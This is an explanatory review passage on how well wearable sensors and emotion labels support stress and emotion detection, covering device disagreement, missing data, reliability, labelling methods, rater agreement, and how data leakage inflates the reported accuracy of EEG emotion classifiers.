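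Peeters, Dirks and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement*, put an EmbracePlus and a Shimmer3 about a centimetre apart on the same wrist. The Shimmer3 used gelled electrodes, which hold contact better. The researchers cleaned the skin with alcohol and waited 15 minutes for the signals to settle, but they still had to exclude 12 of the 53 participants because of impossible readings, seven from the Shimmer3 and five from the EmbracePlus.

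In the remaining 41 people, the two signals had an average correlation of 0.30. The researchers had set a limit in advance on how large a difference they would accept. Only 44% of the differences in background level and 5% of those in the number of brief responses per minute fell within it. Since the Shimmer3 was also on the wrist, the study shows that the devices disagree, but not how far each one's readings were from a palm recording.

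Both devices registered stress. Participants named the ink colours of mismatched colour words under time pressure, then walked along a plank that appeared in virtual reality to be 80 storeys up. All four EDA measures from the Shimmer3 rose in both tasks. All four from the EmbracePlus rose on the plank, but in the colour task neither the number nor the total size of its brief responses increased. Walking the plank involved movement as well as fear, so movement may explain part of the clearer result in that task.

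In *Selecting optimal wearables for measuring physiological arousal in robot-delivered mindfulness-based exercises* (2024), a wristband and a sensor in a sock both showed skin conductance rising after a stressful task and falling after relaxation, but the two signals had no significant relationship. Two devices can therefore both show that a group became more aroused but give different results for who was most aroused, or when.

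Brandebusemeyer, Georgi and Arnrich (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements*, compared the EmbracePlus with the older E4 in separate groups doing the same memory tasks. The EmbracePlus gave lower background levels but about 46 more brief responses in each two-minute window, or one extra response every 2.6 seconds. Many of these were probably noise, since real responses usually take several seconds to rise and fall. A stress model that counts responses could therefore give very different scores when users upgrade to a newer wristband from the same manufacturer.

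Two devices can also agree because they share the same error. When people wore both wristbands together in *Standardized synchronization and validation pipeline for physiological biomarkers across multiple devices* (2026), the correlations were about 0.60 to 0.70 for the background level and above 0.85 for the fast changes. The paper suggests that the correlation for fast changes may be higher partly because the same movements disturb both devices. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues' pulse data seem to show a similar problem. While people jogged on the spot, a finger sensor and the E4 both showed higher HRV than at rest. Both sensors were probably wrong, because the ECG in Sinichi and colleagues' study showed HRV almost disappearing during cycling.

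### EEG headsets

The brain's signals are tens of millionths of a volt by the time they reach the scalp, and a blink can produce a voltage several times larger. Tense jaw or forehead muscles add fast activity that overlaps the brain waves linked to focus, so someone clenching their teeth could appear to be concentrating hard. Laboratories use conductive gel and check the contact at each electrode, while many consumer headsets use dry or damp electrodes that have to touch the scalp through hair. If a headset shifts, the signal can change at some electrodes and not others, which is a particular problem for measures that compare the left and right sides of the head.

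Researchers often train emotion models on recordings from such headsets. *Wearable-Based Emotion Recognition Using Electrocardiogram and Galvanic Skin Response and Instrumentation Audit* (Kosal Bulbul, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of five public datasets. Two of them, AMIGOS and DREAMER, used an Emotiv headset. A third, ASCERTAIN, used a NeuroSky device with a single dry EEG channel, so its recordings can't be used to compare the two sides of the brain. None of the five datasets reported how well the electrodes conducted through the skin or how the equipment was calibrated. If a model performs poorly on these recordings, researchers can't tell whether the cause is the model or the electrode contact.

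### Moments without a score

One way to deal with bad readings is to discard them. Garmin's watches, for example, score stress only while the wearer is fairly still. This prevents a run from being recorded as stress, but it leaves parts of the day unscored.

Suppose a nurse spends three hours of a shift rushing between patients and five hours sitting at a desk. A perfect stress measure would give 80 for the rushing and 40 for the desk work, for an average of 55 over the shift. A watch that scores only the desk work would give 40. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because whether a value is missing depends on what it would have been. Wearing the watch for more days would not help, since it would miss the same kind of moment every day.

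In *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) had 52 nurses in Taiwan wear a Garmin band for 90 days. They obtained a daily score on 3,268 of 4,680 possible days. On the other 30%, the nurse did not wear the band or it produced no score. The typical surgical nurse had scores on 93% of days, compared with 60% for the typical emergency nurse. If emergency nurses were more likely to lack a score on their worst days, the study would underestimate their stress, and the researchers could not tell from the scores alone whether this happened. They set no minimum wearing time, so a day with very few readings counted as much as a full one.

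Switching off stress measurement during movement doesn't entirely remove the effect of movement, because a nurse's heart takes time to return to its resting rhythm after she sits down. Daily stress scores were about one point higher for every extra 1,000 steps. Hsu and colleagues think steps may reflect a heavy workload, but they acknowledge that activity may still affect the score.

Other devices make it less clear when they discard readings. Bent and colleagues found that some wearables seem to drop data that fail an internal quality check, and even when the wearer was at rest, a Fitbit was missing 19% of the expected values. Researchers often fill such gaps by drawing a smooth curve between the readings on either side. The record then looks complete, but it omits any brief skin response that occurred during the gap.

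### People whose skin barely responds

Some people show little or no change in skin conductance even when something startles or frightens them. Researchers call them non-responders and often leave them out. In *Neural Control of Autonomic Arousal During Threat Anticipation* (2026), nine of the 69 participants were non-responders.

The number of people classed as non-responders depends on how a study defines a skin conductance response. Lonsdorf, Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues (2019), in *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions*, reviewed six months of research on fear conditioning, in which people learn that one signal predicts something unpleasant, such as a shock, and another does not. Sixteen of the 50 papers excluded non-responders, who made up between 0% and 14% of participants. The smallest change that counted as a response ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 microsiemens,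 the unit of skin conductance, and the events expected to produce one also differed between papers.

Excluding people with weak EDA responses can change a study's findings. Wlad, Struckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion anticipation and processing in depression*, measured EDA from the palm while people with and without depression looked at pictures. They excluded anyone whose responses were below 0.01 microsiemens in at least half of the trials. This removed 19 of 41 patients and 31 of 44 healthy volunteers, leaving about half of the patients and the most responsive 30% of the volunteers. Some of the excluded people may have responded normally, because the equipment had failed to record some signals. Among those who remained, patients reacted more strongly than volunteers to unpleasant pictures (p = 0.016). That difference disappeared when the researchers put the excluded people back,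 while the other results stayed similar.

Who drops out varies from study to study. Lonsdorf and colleagues found that another common exclusion, that of "non-learners", tended to remove anxious people. Non-learners may sweat a lot but react no more to the threatening signal than to the safe one. *Computational modeling of threat learning reveals links with anxiety and neuroanatomy* (2022) excluded the skin conductance data of 136 people for missing values or extreme responses. These people were older than the rest but no more anxious.

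Leaving non-responders out of tests of a stress detector overstates its accuracy for users. If a model that relies on EDA is right 90% of the time for people who respond, and has to guess between two equally common states for the 10% who don't, its overall accuracy is 86%. That is only four percentage points lower than its accuracy for responders, but the model is right only half the time for non-responders, and nothing on the screen distinguishes their scores from anyone else's.

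### Repeating the measurement

Test-retest reliability is how consistent people's scores are when someone measures them again later. Rogers, Himariotis and colleagues (2025), in *Test–Retest Reliability and Concurrent Validity of Photoplethysmography Finger Sensor*, used a typical design for resting HRV. They recorded five minutes of heartbeats from 45 people lying down and sitting, then did the same 48 hours later. The usual summary of such data is the intraclass correlation:

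intraclass correlation = variance between people / total variance

The intraclass correlation is the variance between people divided by the total variance, which also includes the variation between one person's repeated scores. If resting heart rate variability has a variance of 400 between people and another 400 from one day to the next, the intraclass correlation is 400 / 800, or 0.5. A value near 1 means that the measurement distinguishes people well, and a value near 0 means that one person's scores differ about as much as those of different people. The result depends on who takes part. In a group of similar people, with a variance of only 100 between them, the same device and daily variation would give 100 / 500, or 0.2.

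The same statistic can compare devices instead of days. In *Effects of Missing Data on Heart Rate Variability Measured From A Smartwatch* (2025), it ranged from 0.07 to 0.47 for most HRV measures in a comparison of a Garmin watch with a Polar heart monitor. Only five people took part, so these values are very uncertain.

After adjusting for age, shift, steps and several other factors, Hsu and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.142 between a nurse's stress scores on any two days. About 14% of the remaining variance was therefore between nurses, and 86% was between days for the same nurse. A single day's score is very weak evidence of whether a nurse usually scores higher than similar colleagues.

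Averaging readings over several days makes them more reliable. If every pair of days has the same correlation r, the reliability of an average over k days is k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). With r at 0.142, reliability is about 0.54 for a week and 0.91 for 59 days, the median in this study. The figure for one day may be low because some days are more stressful than others, rather than because the band is inaccurate. Separating real change from sensor error would require a second band on the same nurse at the same time.

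Averaging improves the estimate of someone's usual level, but many uses of stress sensors depend on a change, such as the rise from rest to an exam. Changes are often less reliable than levels, because subtracting one score from another removes much of the stable difference between people and keeps the error from both. If the two scores have the same variance and reliability, and their errors are unrelated, then:

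reliability of the change = (reliability of each score − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose that skin conductance has a reliability of 0.8 both at rest and under stress, and that the two levels correlate at 0.7 because some people sweat more than others. The reliability of the change is then (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or about 0.33, so about two-thirds of the variation in measured change is error, even though each reading is fairly reliable on its own.

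If a frightening task raises each person's skin conductance by nearly the same amount, the average increase will be easy to detect, but there will be little real difference between people for the device to measure. A significant average increase, like those Peeters and colleagues found, is therefore no evidence that the device can identify who is coping badly.

### What unreliable scores do to a correlation

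Random error also hides relationships between measures. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If the true correlation between stress and HRV is 0.5, but the questionnaire and the sensor each have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.25. A study needs about 30 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 120 to have the same chance of detecting 0.25. Many of the studies above have far fewer than 120.

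If a sensor and a questionnaire each have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect relationship between the things they measure would produce an observed correlation of only 0.5. A weak correlation therefore doesn't prove either that those things are related or that they are unrelated. A researcher who blames unreliable measurement for a weak correlation should show how unreliable the measurement was.

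The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is doubtful when both come from the same wrist. A loose strap can disturb the pulse and skin conductance readings at once, making them appear to rise together. Such shared errors can make a correlation look stronger than it is. Hsu and colleagues give a similar warning about steps and stress scores, which came from the same band.

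## Where the emotion labels come from and what they measure

A model can learn only the distinctions in its labels, so a stress score can be invalid even if the sensor is perfect. If the training data labels people as stressed when they are giving a speech to a panel, a high score means that the wearer's signals resemble those of people giving speeches. *Can we say a cat is a cat?* (2024) lists four sources of labels for physiological recordings: the stimulus or task, the person's own report, an outside observer, and the bodily signals themselves. These sources can give the same minute of data different labels, so a model trained on labels from one source may do badly when tested on labels from another.

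### Labels from the film or task

Stimulus labels record what researchers showed people or asked them to do. They are easy to produce and precisely timed, and everyone who watches the same clip gets the same label. WESAD uses them, as do two popular EEG datasets, SEED and SEED-IV. Participants in both EEG datasets described their feelings after each film clip, but the labels are the researchers' own categories for the clips (Kukhilava, Tsmindashvili et al., 2025, *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*), so someone who was not amused by a comedy is still labeled "positive".

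People often don't feel what a film is meant to make them feel. For *CAST-Phys* (2025), 61 people watched eighteen videos intended to produce nine combinations of valence and arousal. More than 60% of viewers reported the intended combination for the videos in three of the nine combinations and for one video in a fourth, but not for the rest. Sometimes viewers felt the intended arousal but split between pleasant and unpleasant, so the average valence was neutral although neither group found the video neutral.

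Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *MAD*, collected two kinds of emotion label for the same recordings. Eighteen people wore an EEG headset while watching 16 clips and reported their own emotion after each one (the felt label). Fifty other people had already labelled the clips (the film label). The researchers trained a separate classifier for each person on the first ten clips and tested it on the last six. With three classes (positive, negative and neutral), accuracy was 89% on the film labels and 69% on the felt labels. With four classes (happy, fearful, sad and neutral), it was 91% on the film labels and 41% on the felt labels.

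Guo and colleagues conclude that brain responses to the emotion in a film are more consistent, while felt labels vary more with the individual. Their own figures suggest that other factors also contributed. Participants' reports matched the film label 89% of the time. If the match was as close for the test clips, a classifier that got 91% of the film labels right would also get at least 80% of the felt labels right. A classifier trained on the felt labels got only 41% right. Ten clips per person may have left too few examples of some felt emotions to learn from. The film labels may also have been easy to predict because all four neutral clips showed landscapes, and a classifier can learn to recognise the video instead of the emotion.

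The four-class labels are also imprecise. Guo and colleagues put the clips labelled "angry" under "fearful", and a disgusting clip from a documentary about mosquitoes under "sad".

Researchers who train a model on stimulus labels can claim that it distinguishes people doing one task from people doing another. To claim that it detects fear, they also need evidence that the frightening clips frightened the people who watched them.

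### Ratings from 1 to 9, cut in two

Self-report labels measure what people say they feel. DEAP (Koelstra, Mühl and colleagues, 2012), one of the most widely used datasets with such labels, contains recordings of brain activity, pulse, sweating and other signals from 32 people, who each watched 40 one-minute excerpts from music videos. After each excerpt, they rated valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control they felt) on continuous scales from 1 to 9, illustrated with cartoon figures. They rated how much they liked the video separately, because people can like a song that makes them sad. Liking and valence had an average correlation of 0.62, so they overlapped only partly.

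Koelstra and colleagues split each rating scale in the middle to get the categories they needed to train classifiers. A video rated 4.9 for arousal became "low" and one rated 5.1 became "high", although the viewer may hardly have noticed a difference between them. A video rated 9 was put in the same class as one rated 5.1. The accuracy figure therefore counts misclassifying a video rated 4.9 as the same size of error as misclassifying one rated 1.

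Such borderline cases are probably common, because the average arousal rating for each of Koelstra and colleagues' four groups of videos was within a point of the cutoff. The videos chosen as calm averaged 4.3 (unpleasant) and 4.7 (pleasant), and those chosen as exciting averaged 5.7 and 5.9.

Other researchers have split the same scale at other points. Kukhilava and colleagues reviewed 216 papers on recognising emotion from EEG and found seven different rules for splitting DEAP's ratings into two classes. *Milmer* (2025) also tests a three-class version. The table shows how the two borderline ratings are classified.

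| Rule | Rating of 4.9 | Rating of 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| High means above 5 | Low | High |
| High means above 4 | High | High |
| 1–3 low, 4–6 medium, 7–9 high | Medium | Medium |

The three-class rule, as *Milmer* describes it, doesn't cover a rating of 3.5, which DEAP's scale allows.

Kukhilava and colleagues report that lowering the cutoff for "high valence" from 5 to 4 raises the share of recordings in that class from 56.5% to 72.2%. Nearly one recording in six changes class, although the recordings and the viewers' ratings stay the same. The accuracy of a program that always outputs "high" would also rise from 56.5% to 72.2%. A model with 70% accuracy is therefore well ahead of that program with a cutoff of 5 but slightly behind it with a cutoff of 4, so accuracies from papers with different cutoffs are not comparable.

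A fixed cut also assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Yin and Zhang (2020), in *A Efficient Multimodal Framework for Large Scale Emotion Recognition*, argue that the same score can correspond to opposite states in different people, and calculate a separate threshold for each person. Suppose Ana's ratings run from 2 to 6 and Ben's from 5.5 to 9. A cut at 5 labels all of Ben's videos "high", while a personal cut gives each of them both "high" and "low" videos. This is an improvement if Ana and Ben felt much the same and Ben just gives generous ratings. But if Ben enjoyed the videos more, the personal cut removes a real difference, and we can't tell which is true from the ratings alone. After a personal cut, "high" means high for that person, so the labels can no longer be used to compare people.

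### What self-reports miss

*Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life* (Colman, Van Daele et al., 2026) reviewed 108 studies in which people reported their stress on a smartphone. Of the 114 sets of questions in these studies, 84 consisted of a single question, such as "How stressed do you feel right now?" Researchers use single questions because people will answer one several times a day but may not put up with ten. However, with only one question, researchers can't check whether answers to related questions fit together, or tell whether "stressed" meant busy to one person and frightened to another. Only a minority of the studies reported any evidence of validity or reliability. Many borrowed questions from established questionnaires that weren't designed to measure stress at a particular moment.

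Memory is another source of error. Thirty of the 114 sets covered a period, such as the day so far, rather than the present moment. But asking about the present interrupts whatever the person is doing. *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* describes a study in which 32 people debated in pairs, and the researchers collected the ratings afterwards to avoid interrupting them. Each participant watched a video of their own face and upper body and rated their emotions for every five seconds of the roughly ten-minute debate. The researchers told participants to report what they had felt rather than what they saw in their faces, but acknowledge that watching themselves may have made participants judge as an observer would.

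A person's mood can also affect their answer. *Can we say a cat is a cat?* gives the example of someone in a sad mood who perceives a happy situation as sad. Someone leaving a job they loved for a better one may be happy and sad at once, but can't report both on a single valence scale. They could perhaps choose the middle, but so do people who feel little. Some people struggle to name their feelings, a difficulty that psychologists call alexithymia when it is marked. They may know that their heart is pounding without knowing whether they are angry or anxious.

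### Why researchers still ask

Still, nobody is better placed to report a feeling than the person who has it. If a wristband shows high skin conductance while its wearer claims to be calm, the reading can't prove that the wearer is in denial, because skin conductance doesn't measure the feeling itself. Colman and colleagues similarly consider self-report crucial because bodily responses are not specific to stress, and they note that stress-prediction models are only as valid as the reports used to train them.

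This is a strong argument for treating people as the best source on what they feel now. It is weaker for what they felt last week, or for whether one person's 7 on a rating scale means the same as another's. It doesn't cover every state that sensors are said to detect, because a driver, for example, can feel alert while close to falling asleep. It also doesn't apply to people with a reason to lie, such as employees whose manager will see the answers.

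A model trained on self-reports learns from any misreports they contain. This is a problem for those who, like Hagos and Aryal, promote sensors because people misreport their feelings. Random errors may average out over many examples, but if most people understate their anger, the model will learn to understate it too. Agreement with self-reports therefore can't show that the model is more accurate than the self-reports.

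Self-reports are often hard to predict from sensor data. *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025) describes a comparison of intended, self-reported and observed emotions in which models did worst on the self-reports. Singh and colleagues compared 19 datasets and found that models did better on those with expert labels or reports collected during daily life than on those with ratings given after the event. They attribute this to labels that are accurate and match the recordings in time. That may be right, but the datasets also differ in tasks and participants, and a label can be easy to predict without being correct.

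### Labels from observers

Observers label what they can see and hear, so their labels measure the emotion a person appears to have. For *IEMOCAP*, Busso and colleagues (2008) recorded actors in scripted and improvised conversations and split the recordings into 10,039 speaking turns, averaging 4.5 seconds each. Three students watched the video of each turn and chose from nine emotion categories, including neutral, or "other". The researchers used the most common choice as the label.

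Six of the actors also labelled their own improvised scenes. Their labels matched the majority label 60% of the time on average, and only 44% for one actress, compared with 79% for the student raters. The comparison favours the students because their own votes produced the majority label, but Busso and colleagues still consider the difference significant. In a second 2008 paper, Busso assumes that people are better at recognising their own emotions, and finds that the actors chose more specific emotions for themselves, with more extreme levels of valence and arousal. The observers may have missed part of what the actors felt, or the actors may have labelled what they were trying to convey.

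Observer labels can support the claim that someone looks or sounds angry to people like the raters. A call centre that wants to know how its staff come across may need only this. But an employer that uses such labels to decide whether employees are distressed will miss anyone who hides it well.

### Labels from another bodily measure

Some researchers use one bodily signal to label another. A common choice is cortisol, a hormone that the adrenal glands release during stress and that laboratories can measure in saliva or hair. Measuring it doesn't depend on the person's memory, honesty or vocabulary. But cortisol in saliva usually peaks twenty minutes or more after a stressful event begins, and hair accumulates it over weeks and months, so neither can label a particular minute of wristband data.

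Cortisol also may not track how stressed people feel. Among the studies that Colman and colleagues reviewed, two found no significant association between stress reported on a phone and cortisol in hair, and another found none with cortisol in saliva. One study found a small association between reported stress and heart rate variability (HRV). Self-reports and hormone readings capture different processes on different timescales, so a weak association doesn't prove that either is wrong. Researchers can claim that a model trained on cortisol predicts cortisol, which may be just what someone studying stress hormones and heart disease wants.

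Training becomes circular if the label comes from the same signal as the model's input. Suppose a developer labels every minute with low heart rate variability as "stress", then trains a model to predict that label from the same heartbeat data. The model can reach almost perfect accuracy by learning the developer's formula, even if none of the wearers was ever stressed.

### How much raters agree beyond chance

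When several people label the same recordings, researchers can measure how well they agree. The percentage of matching labels is misleading if one label is much more common than the rest, as "neutral" usually is. In K-EmoCon's debates, most ratings were neutral, whether they came from the participants, their partners or five outside raters.

Suppose that two raters each label 100 clips as neutral or emotional:

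| | Rater B: neutral | Rater B: emotional |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rater A: neutral | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A: emotional | 10 | 10 |

Each rater calls 80% of the clips neutral, and they agree on 70 + 10 = 80 clips, or 80%. But they would often agree even if they ignored the clips and gave out labels at random in those proportions. Both would choose neutral for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of clips and emotional for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters achieved:

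kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The low value makes sense because Rater B agreed on only half of the clips that Rater A called emotional, and an emotion detector has to find those clips.

If both raters had instead called half of the clips neutral, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Because kappa depends on how common each label is, values from different datasets are hard to compare. Kappa also counts shared errors as agreement, such as when both raters mistake a polite smile for happiness.

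Busso and colleagues report a multi-rater kappa of 0.27 for IEMOCAP. It rose to 0.35 when they merged happiness with excitement and put fear, disgust and surprise into "other", so part of the disagreement was over closely related words.

Observers' labels often agree poorly with those of the people they are judging. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then asked strangers and large language models to label the same posts. Kappa with the original labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The language models, which date from 2023 and 2024, did better than the strangers overall. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found similarly low agreement in customer-service chats, where Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, was 0.21. Both studies used text, which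 leaves out tone of voice and facial expression, so they show that observers' labels can differ widely from a person's own account, but not how much they would differ with video.

### Disagreement in IEMOCAP

*Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (Larsen, Das and colleagues, March 2026) uses the IEMOCAP dataset to argue against giving each recording a single emotion category. The human raters all chose the same category for only about 20% of utterances, and nearly 25% had no majority label.

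The paper also reports a much lower figure for agreement among machine-learning models, rather than human raters. Larsen and colleagues ran three ready-made models, one each for text, voice and face, on the same utterances. All three gave the same emotion in 4.18% of cases, and each gave a different one in 54%.

Larsen and colleagues take this as a sign that words, voice and face carry different emotional information, but poor models are at least as likely an explanation. Three models guessing at random among six equally likely emotions would all agree 2.8% of the time and all differ 56% of the time, which is close to the rates for the real models. The 20% for human raters is better evidence that the emotions were ambiguous.

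Even when models agree, their label can be wrong. In one clip, an actor with an exaggerated smile says, "Look. It's a nice day. Why are we arguing?" All three models labelled the clip happy, but the raters heard anger or frustration.

When Larsen and colleagues kept only the utterances on which raters largely agreed, the voice model's F1 score rose from 0.33 to 0.50. Researchers who test only on such clear cases will get better results than a product would in ordinary conversation, which also includes unclear ones.

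### Alternatives to a single category

Larsen and colleagues propose replacing categories with continuous dimensions such as valence and arousal, though they don't regard dimensional methods as fully mature. For DEAP, a model would then predict the ratings themselves, so confusing a 4.9 with a 5.1 would count as a tiny error. This would not help with mixed feelings or with people who use the scale differently. Raters don't always agree on dimensions, either. In IEMOCAP, the consistency between two raters (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.81 for valence but only 0.61 for arousal. The lower figure is a problem for wearables that measure sweating, which is more closely linked to arousal than to valence.

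Ordinal labels record whether a feeling went up or down, not its exact level. If one rater raises a person's arousal score from 0.2 to 0.4 and another raises it from 0.6 to 0.8, they disagree about the level but agree about the change. Wu, Barthet and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations*, cite evidence that people generally agree more on changes than on levels. They tested labels based on the rate of change on two datasets. Models trained on these labels did best on both measures of accuracy for viewers' engagement with video games, which viewers had recorded by scrolling a mouse wheel up or down with no fixed limits. For arousal and valence in conversations, which raters had scored from −1 to 1, the models' advantage was in predicting the direction of change.

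Ordinal labels work well for questions such as whether a breathing exercise helped. They are much less useful for deciding whether someone is too stressed to drive, which depends on their absolute level of stress. A person who has been extremely stressed since breakfast may show no change all day.

Another option is to keep the raters' disagreement as a label distribution, or soft label. If two raters choose anger and one chooses frustration, a majority vote makes the label "anger", while a soft label makes it 67% anger and 33% frustration. Training then penalises confident predictions where the raters disagreed. But the raters could have disagreed because the person felt both emotions, because they read the same emotion differently, or because one of them wasn't paying attention. With only three raters, the percentages are also very coarse. And a soft label still describes how the person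 came across to observers, so it is no closer to what they felt than a majority vote is.

Appraisal labels describe how a person judges a situation, for example whether it threatens something they care about and whether they can cope. Fear and anger tend to involve different judgements, so appraisals can separate them where valence and arousal can't. In *Emo-FilM*, 44 people rated 14 short films on 50 items, including appraisals, motivation and bodily responses. Average agreement between the raters was only 0.38. The heart rate and skin conductance data come from 30 other people who watched the same films. They may not have appraised every scene as the raters did, particularly if the two groups differed in age or background.

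Asking the wearers would avoid that problem, but it takes more questions. Colman and colleagues found 17 sets of phone questions that took this approach, with statements such as "I feel that I cannot cope with the things I have to do". They also describe a newer scale, the Di-Eu-Stress State, which measures distress and eustress separately and has been tested unusually thoroughly against other questionnaires. With such labels, a developer could at least test whether a wristband can tell a happy first date from a bad one.

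## How accuracy is tested and how it becomes inflated

Schmidt and colleagues reached 81% accuracy on WESAD when they trained their model on fourteen people and tested it on the fifteenth. Accuracy would probably have been higher if they had shuffled all 133,000 windows and tested on a random fifth. Each window was almost identical to the next, so about 96% of the test windows would have had at least one near-copy in the training data, and a model can label a window correctly by matching it to its near-copy.

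This is an example of data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during training or selection. Researchers prevent it by holding out some data, which means keeping it from the model until the final test. The choice of held-out data determines what the accuracy can show. The table lists four common tests, from easiest to hardest.

| Held-out data | What a high score can show | What else could explain it |
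|---|---|---|
| Random windows | The model can fill gaps in recordings it was trained on | It recognises the recording |
| Whole trials (one film or task each) | It works on new material for people it was trained on | Films with the same label share other features |
| Whole people | It works on new people in the same experiment | It recognises the film or task |
| People and films together | It works on new people with new material | It relies on this laboratory, this device or this kind of film |

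The most relevant test depends on how the device will be used, and it isn't always the hardest one. A watch that each owner calibrates doesn't need to work on other people, but it has to keep working over time, so its makers should test it on whole days of data that were excluded from training. A wristband that employees wear without calibrating it has to work on people whose data its developers never had.

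### Random windows and whole trials

*The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of choosing random windows rather than whole trials. It used the EEG recordings in DEAP, which has 40 one-minute trials per person, one for each music video.

The researchers built a separate classifier for each person. They cut each one-minute trial into equal windows and calculated the signal's strength in five frequency bands. Every window got the label of its trial, which was "high valence" if the person had rated the video above 5 and "low valence" otherwise. The classifier used k-nearest neighbours, which found the five training windows most similar to a new window and output their most common label.

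They then tested it in two ways. For the random test, they divided a person's windows into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test data. For the whole-trial test, they trained on the windows from 39 videos, tested on those from the remaining one, and repeated this for each video.

With uncut trials, accuracy on the random test was about 53%. It rose to over 90% with six windows per trial and to nearly 100% with sixty. On the whole-trial test, which used the same recordings, accuracy stayed at about 52% however finely the researchers cut the trials.

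The classifier's voting rule helps explain why six windows per trial were enough. When one of a trial's six windows is in the test data, about four of the other five are in the training data. These tend to be the most similar windows available because they come from the same minute of the same recording, and they all have the right label. Three of them are enough to win a vote of five. The classifier can therefore get the emotion label right just by matching windows from the same minute.

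Khan and colleagues confirmed this by fitting a watermelon with a 64-channel EEG cap. They recorded for over an hour and extracted 40 one-minute trials with 30-second gaps, to match the structure of DEAP. They labelled the trials 1 or 0 at random, so no classifier could learn anything real from the labels. Yet accuracy on the random test climbed with the number of windows, much as it had for people. The readings from any electrode drift, for example as the contact settles, so windows from the same minute resemble one another even without brain activity.

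Cutting trials into windows is harmless if the windows from each trial are all in the training set or all in the test set. But it doesn't create new evidence about emotion. Someone who watched 40 videos supplies 40 examples of a response to a video, even if the recordings are cut into 2,400 one-second windows.

### Choosing features, settings and checkpoints

Test data can also leak when researchers use it to make choices about the model. DEAP's filtered data has 32 electrodes and four usable frequency bands, which give 128 features per trial. Many of these may have nothing to do with emotion, so researchers often keep only those that differ most between "high" and "low" trials. But among 128 useless features, about six would differ significantly at the usual 5% level by chance. If researchers rank the features using all 40 trials, they will favour those whose chance differences extend to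 the test trials.

Khan and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on 70% of each person's trials and testing it on the other 30% (12 trials). They ranked the features once using all the trials and once using only the training trials. In a separate experiment, they adjusted the classifier's settings, such as the number of neighbours it uses, and kept either the settings that scored best on the test trials or those that scored best within the training trials. The table shows the resulting accuracies.

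| Recording and label | Features ranked on all trials | Features ranked on training trials | Settings chosen on test trials | Settings chosen on training trials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DEAP, valence | 77.4% | 62.2% | 84.4% | 62.5% |
| DEAP, arousal | 76.8% | 62.5% | 82.3% | 60.7% |
| DEAP, dominance | 77.2% | 61.2% | 83.0% | 61.6% |
| Watermelon, random labels | 64.0% | 47.0% | 77.7% | 50.5% |

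Choosing settings on the test trials was the more damaging error. It raised the watermelon's accuracy by 27 percentage points, even though no trial had windows in both the training and test sets. Accuracy is easily inflated this way when the test set is small. Someone who guesses on 12 two-choice trials has about a 7% chance of getting at least nine right, but if 20 people guess independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 78%. Trying many settings and reporting the best is like reporting only the luckiest guesser, although results from different settings of one classifier are not fully independent.

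In deep learning, researchers also make a less visible choice about which version of a model to report. A neural network passes through its training data many times, and researchers usually save a copy, or checkpoint, after each pass. Many papers report the checkpoint that did best on the test data, which amounts to using that data to choose among dozens of models.

Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, measured how much of the resulting gain is real. Their first of two experiments used the SEED dataset, in which 15 people watched film clips labelled positive, neutral or negative. For each recording session, they trained on six clips and set aside two pools of three. They picked the best checkpoint on one pool, scored it on the other, then swapped the pools.

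Choosing among 80 checkpoints rather than five raised a graph neural network's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on the clips used to choose the checkpoint. On other clips from the same session, accuracy changed by −1.2 points (95% interval −2.7 to 0.3). The larger search raised the reported score without making the model better at recognising emotion in those other clips.

The second experiment, in which Suo and colleagues trained on one session and then chose and scored checkpoints on separate clips from another session with the same person, had a more favourable result. On SEED and two related datasets, the wider search raised the graph network's accuracy by 8 to 9 points on the clips used to choose checkpoints and by 2.8 to 4.5 points on the others. For a simpler network, the gain on the other clips ranged from almost nothing to 4.2 points. Some checkpoints therefore suited the new session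 better, so the gain was not entirely due to luck.

However, finding those checkpoints required emotion labels from the same session the model was supposed to predict. When Suo and colleagues chose checkpoints on a separate validation session, the wider search did not clearly improve either network on any of the three datasets. A product could get the gain only by asking its wearer for labels in each new session, and a paper that reports the gain should say so.

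### How common these faults are

Khan and colleagues also reviewed 101 journal articles that used DEAP's EEG data, published from 2017 to 2023 and chosen mainly for how often other researchers had cited them. They looked for four faults:

- **Splitting:** 58 papers appeared to put windows from the same trial in both the training and test data.
- **Settings:** 33 appeared to tune the classifier using the test data.
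- **Feature reduction:** 27 appeared to select or compress features using the whole dataset. Only 37 papers did this step at all, and just two of them clearly did it properly.
- **Picking the best result:** 31 chose their electrodes, features or classifier by comparing accuracies on the test data.

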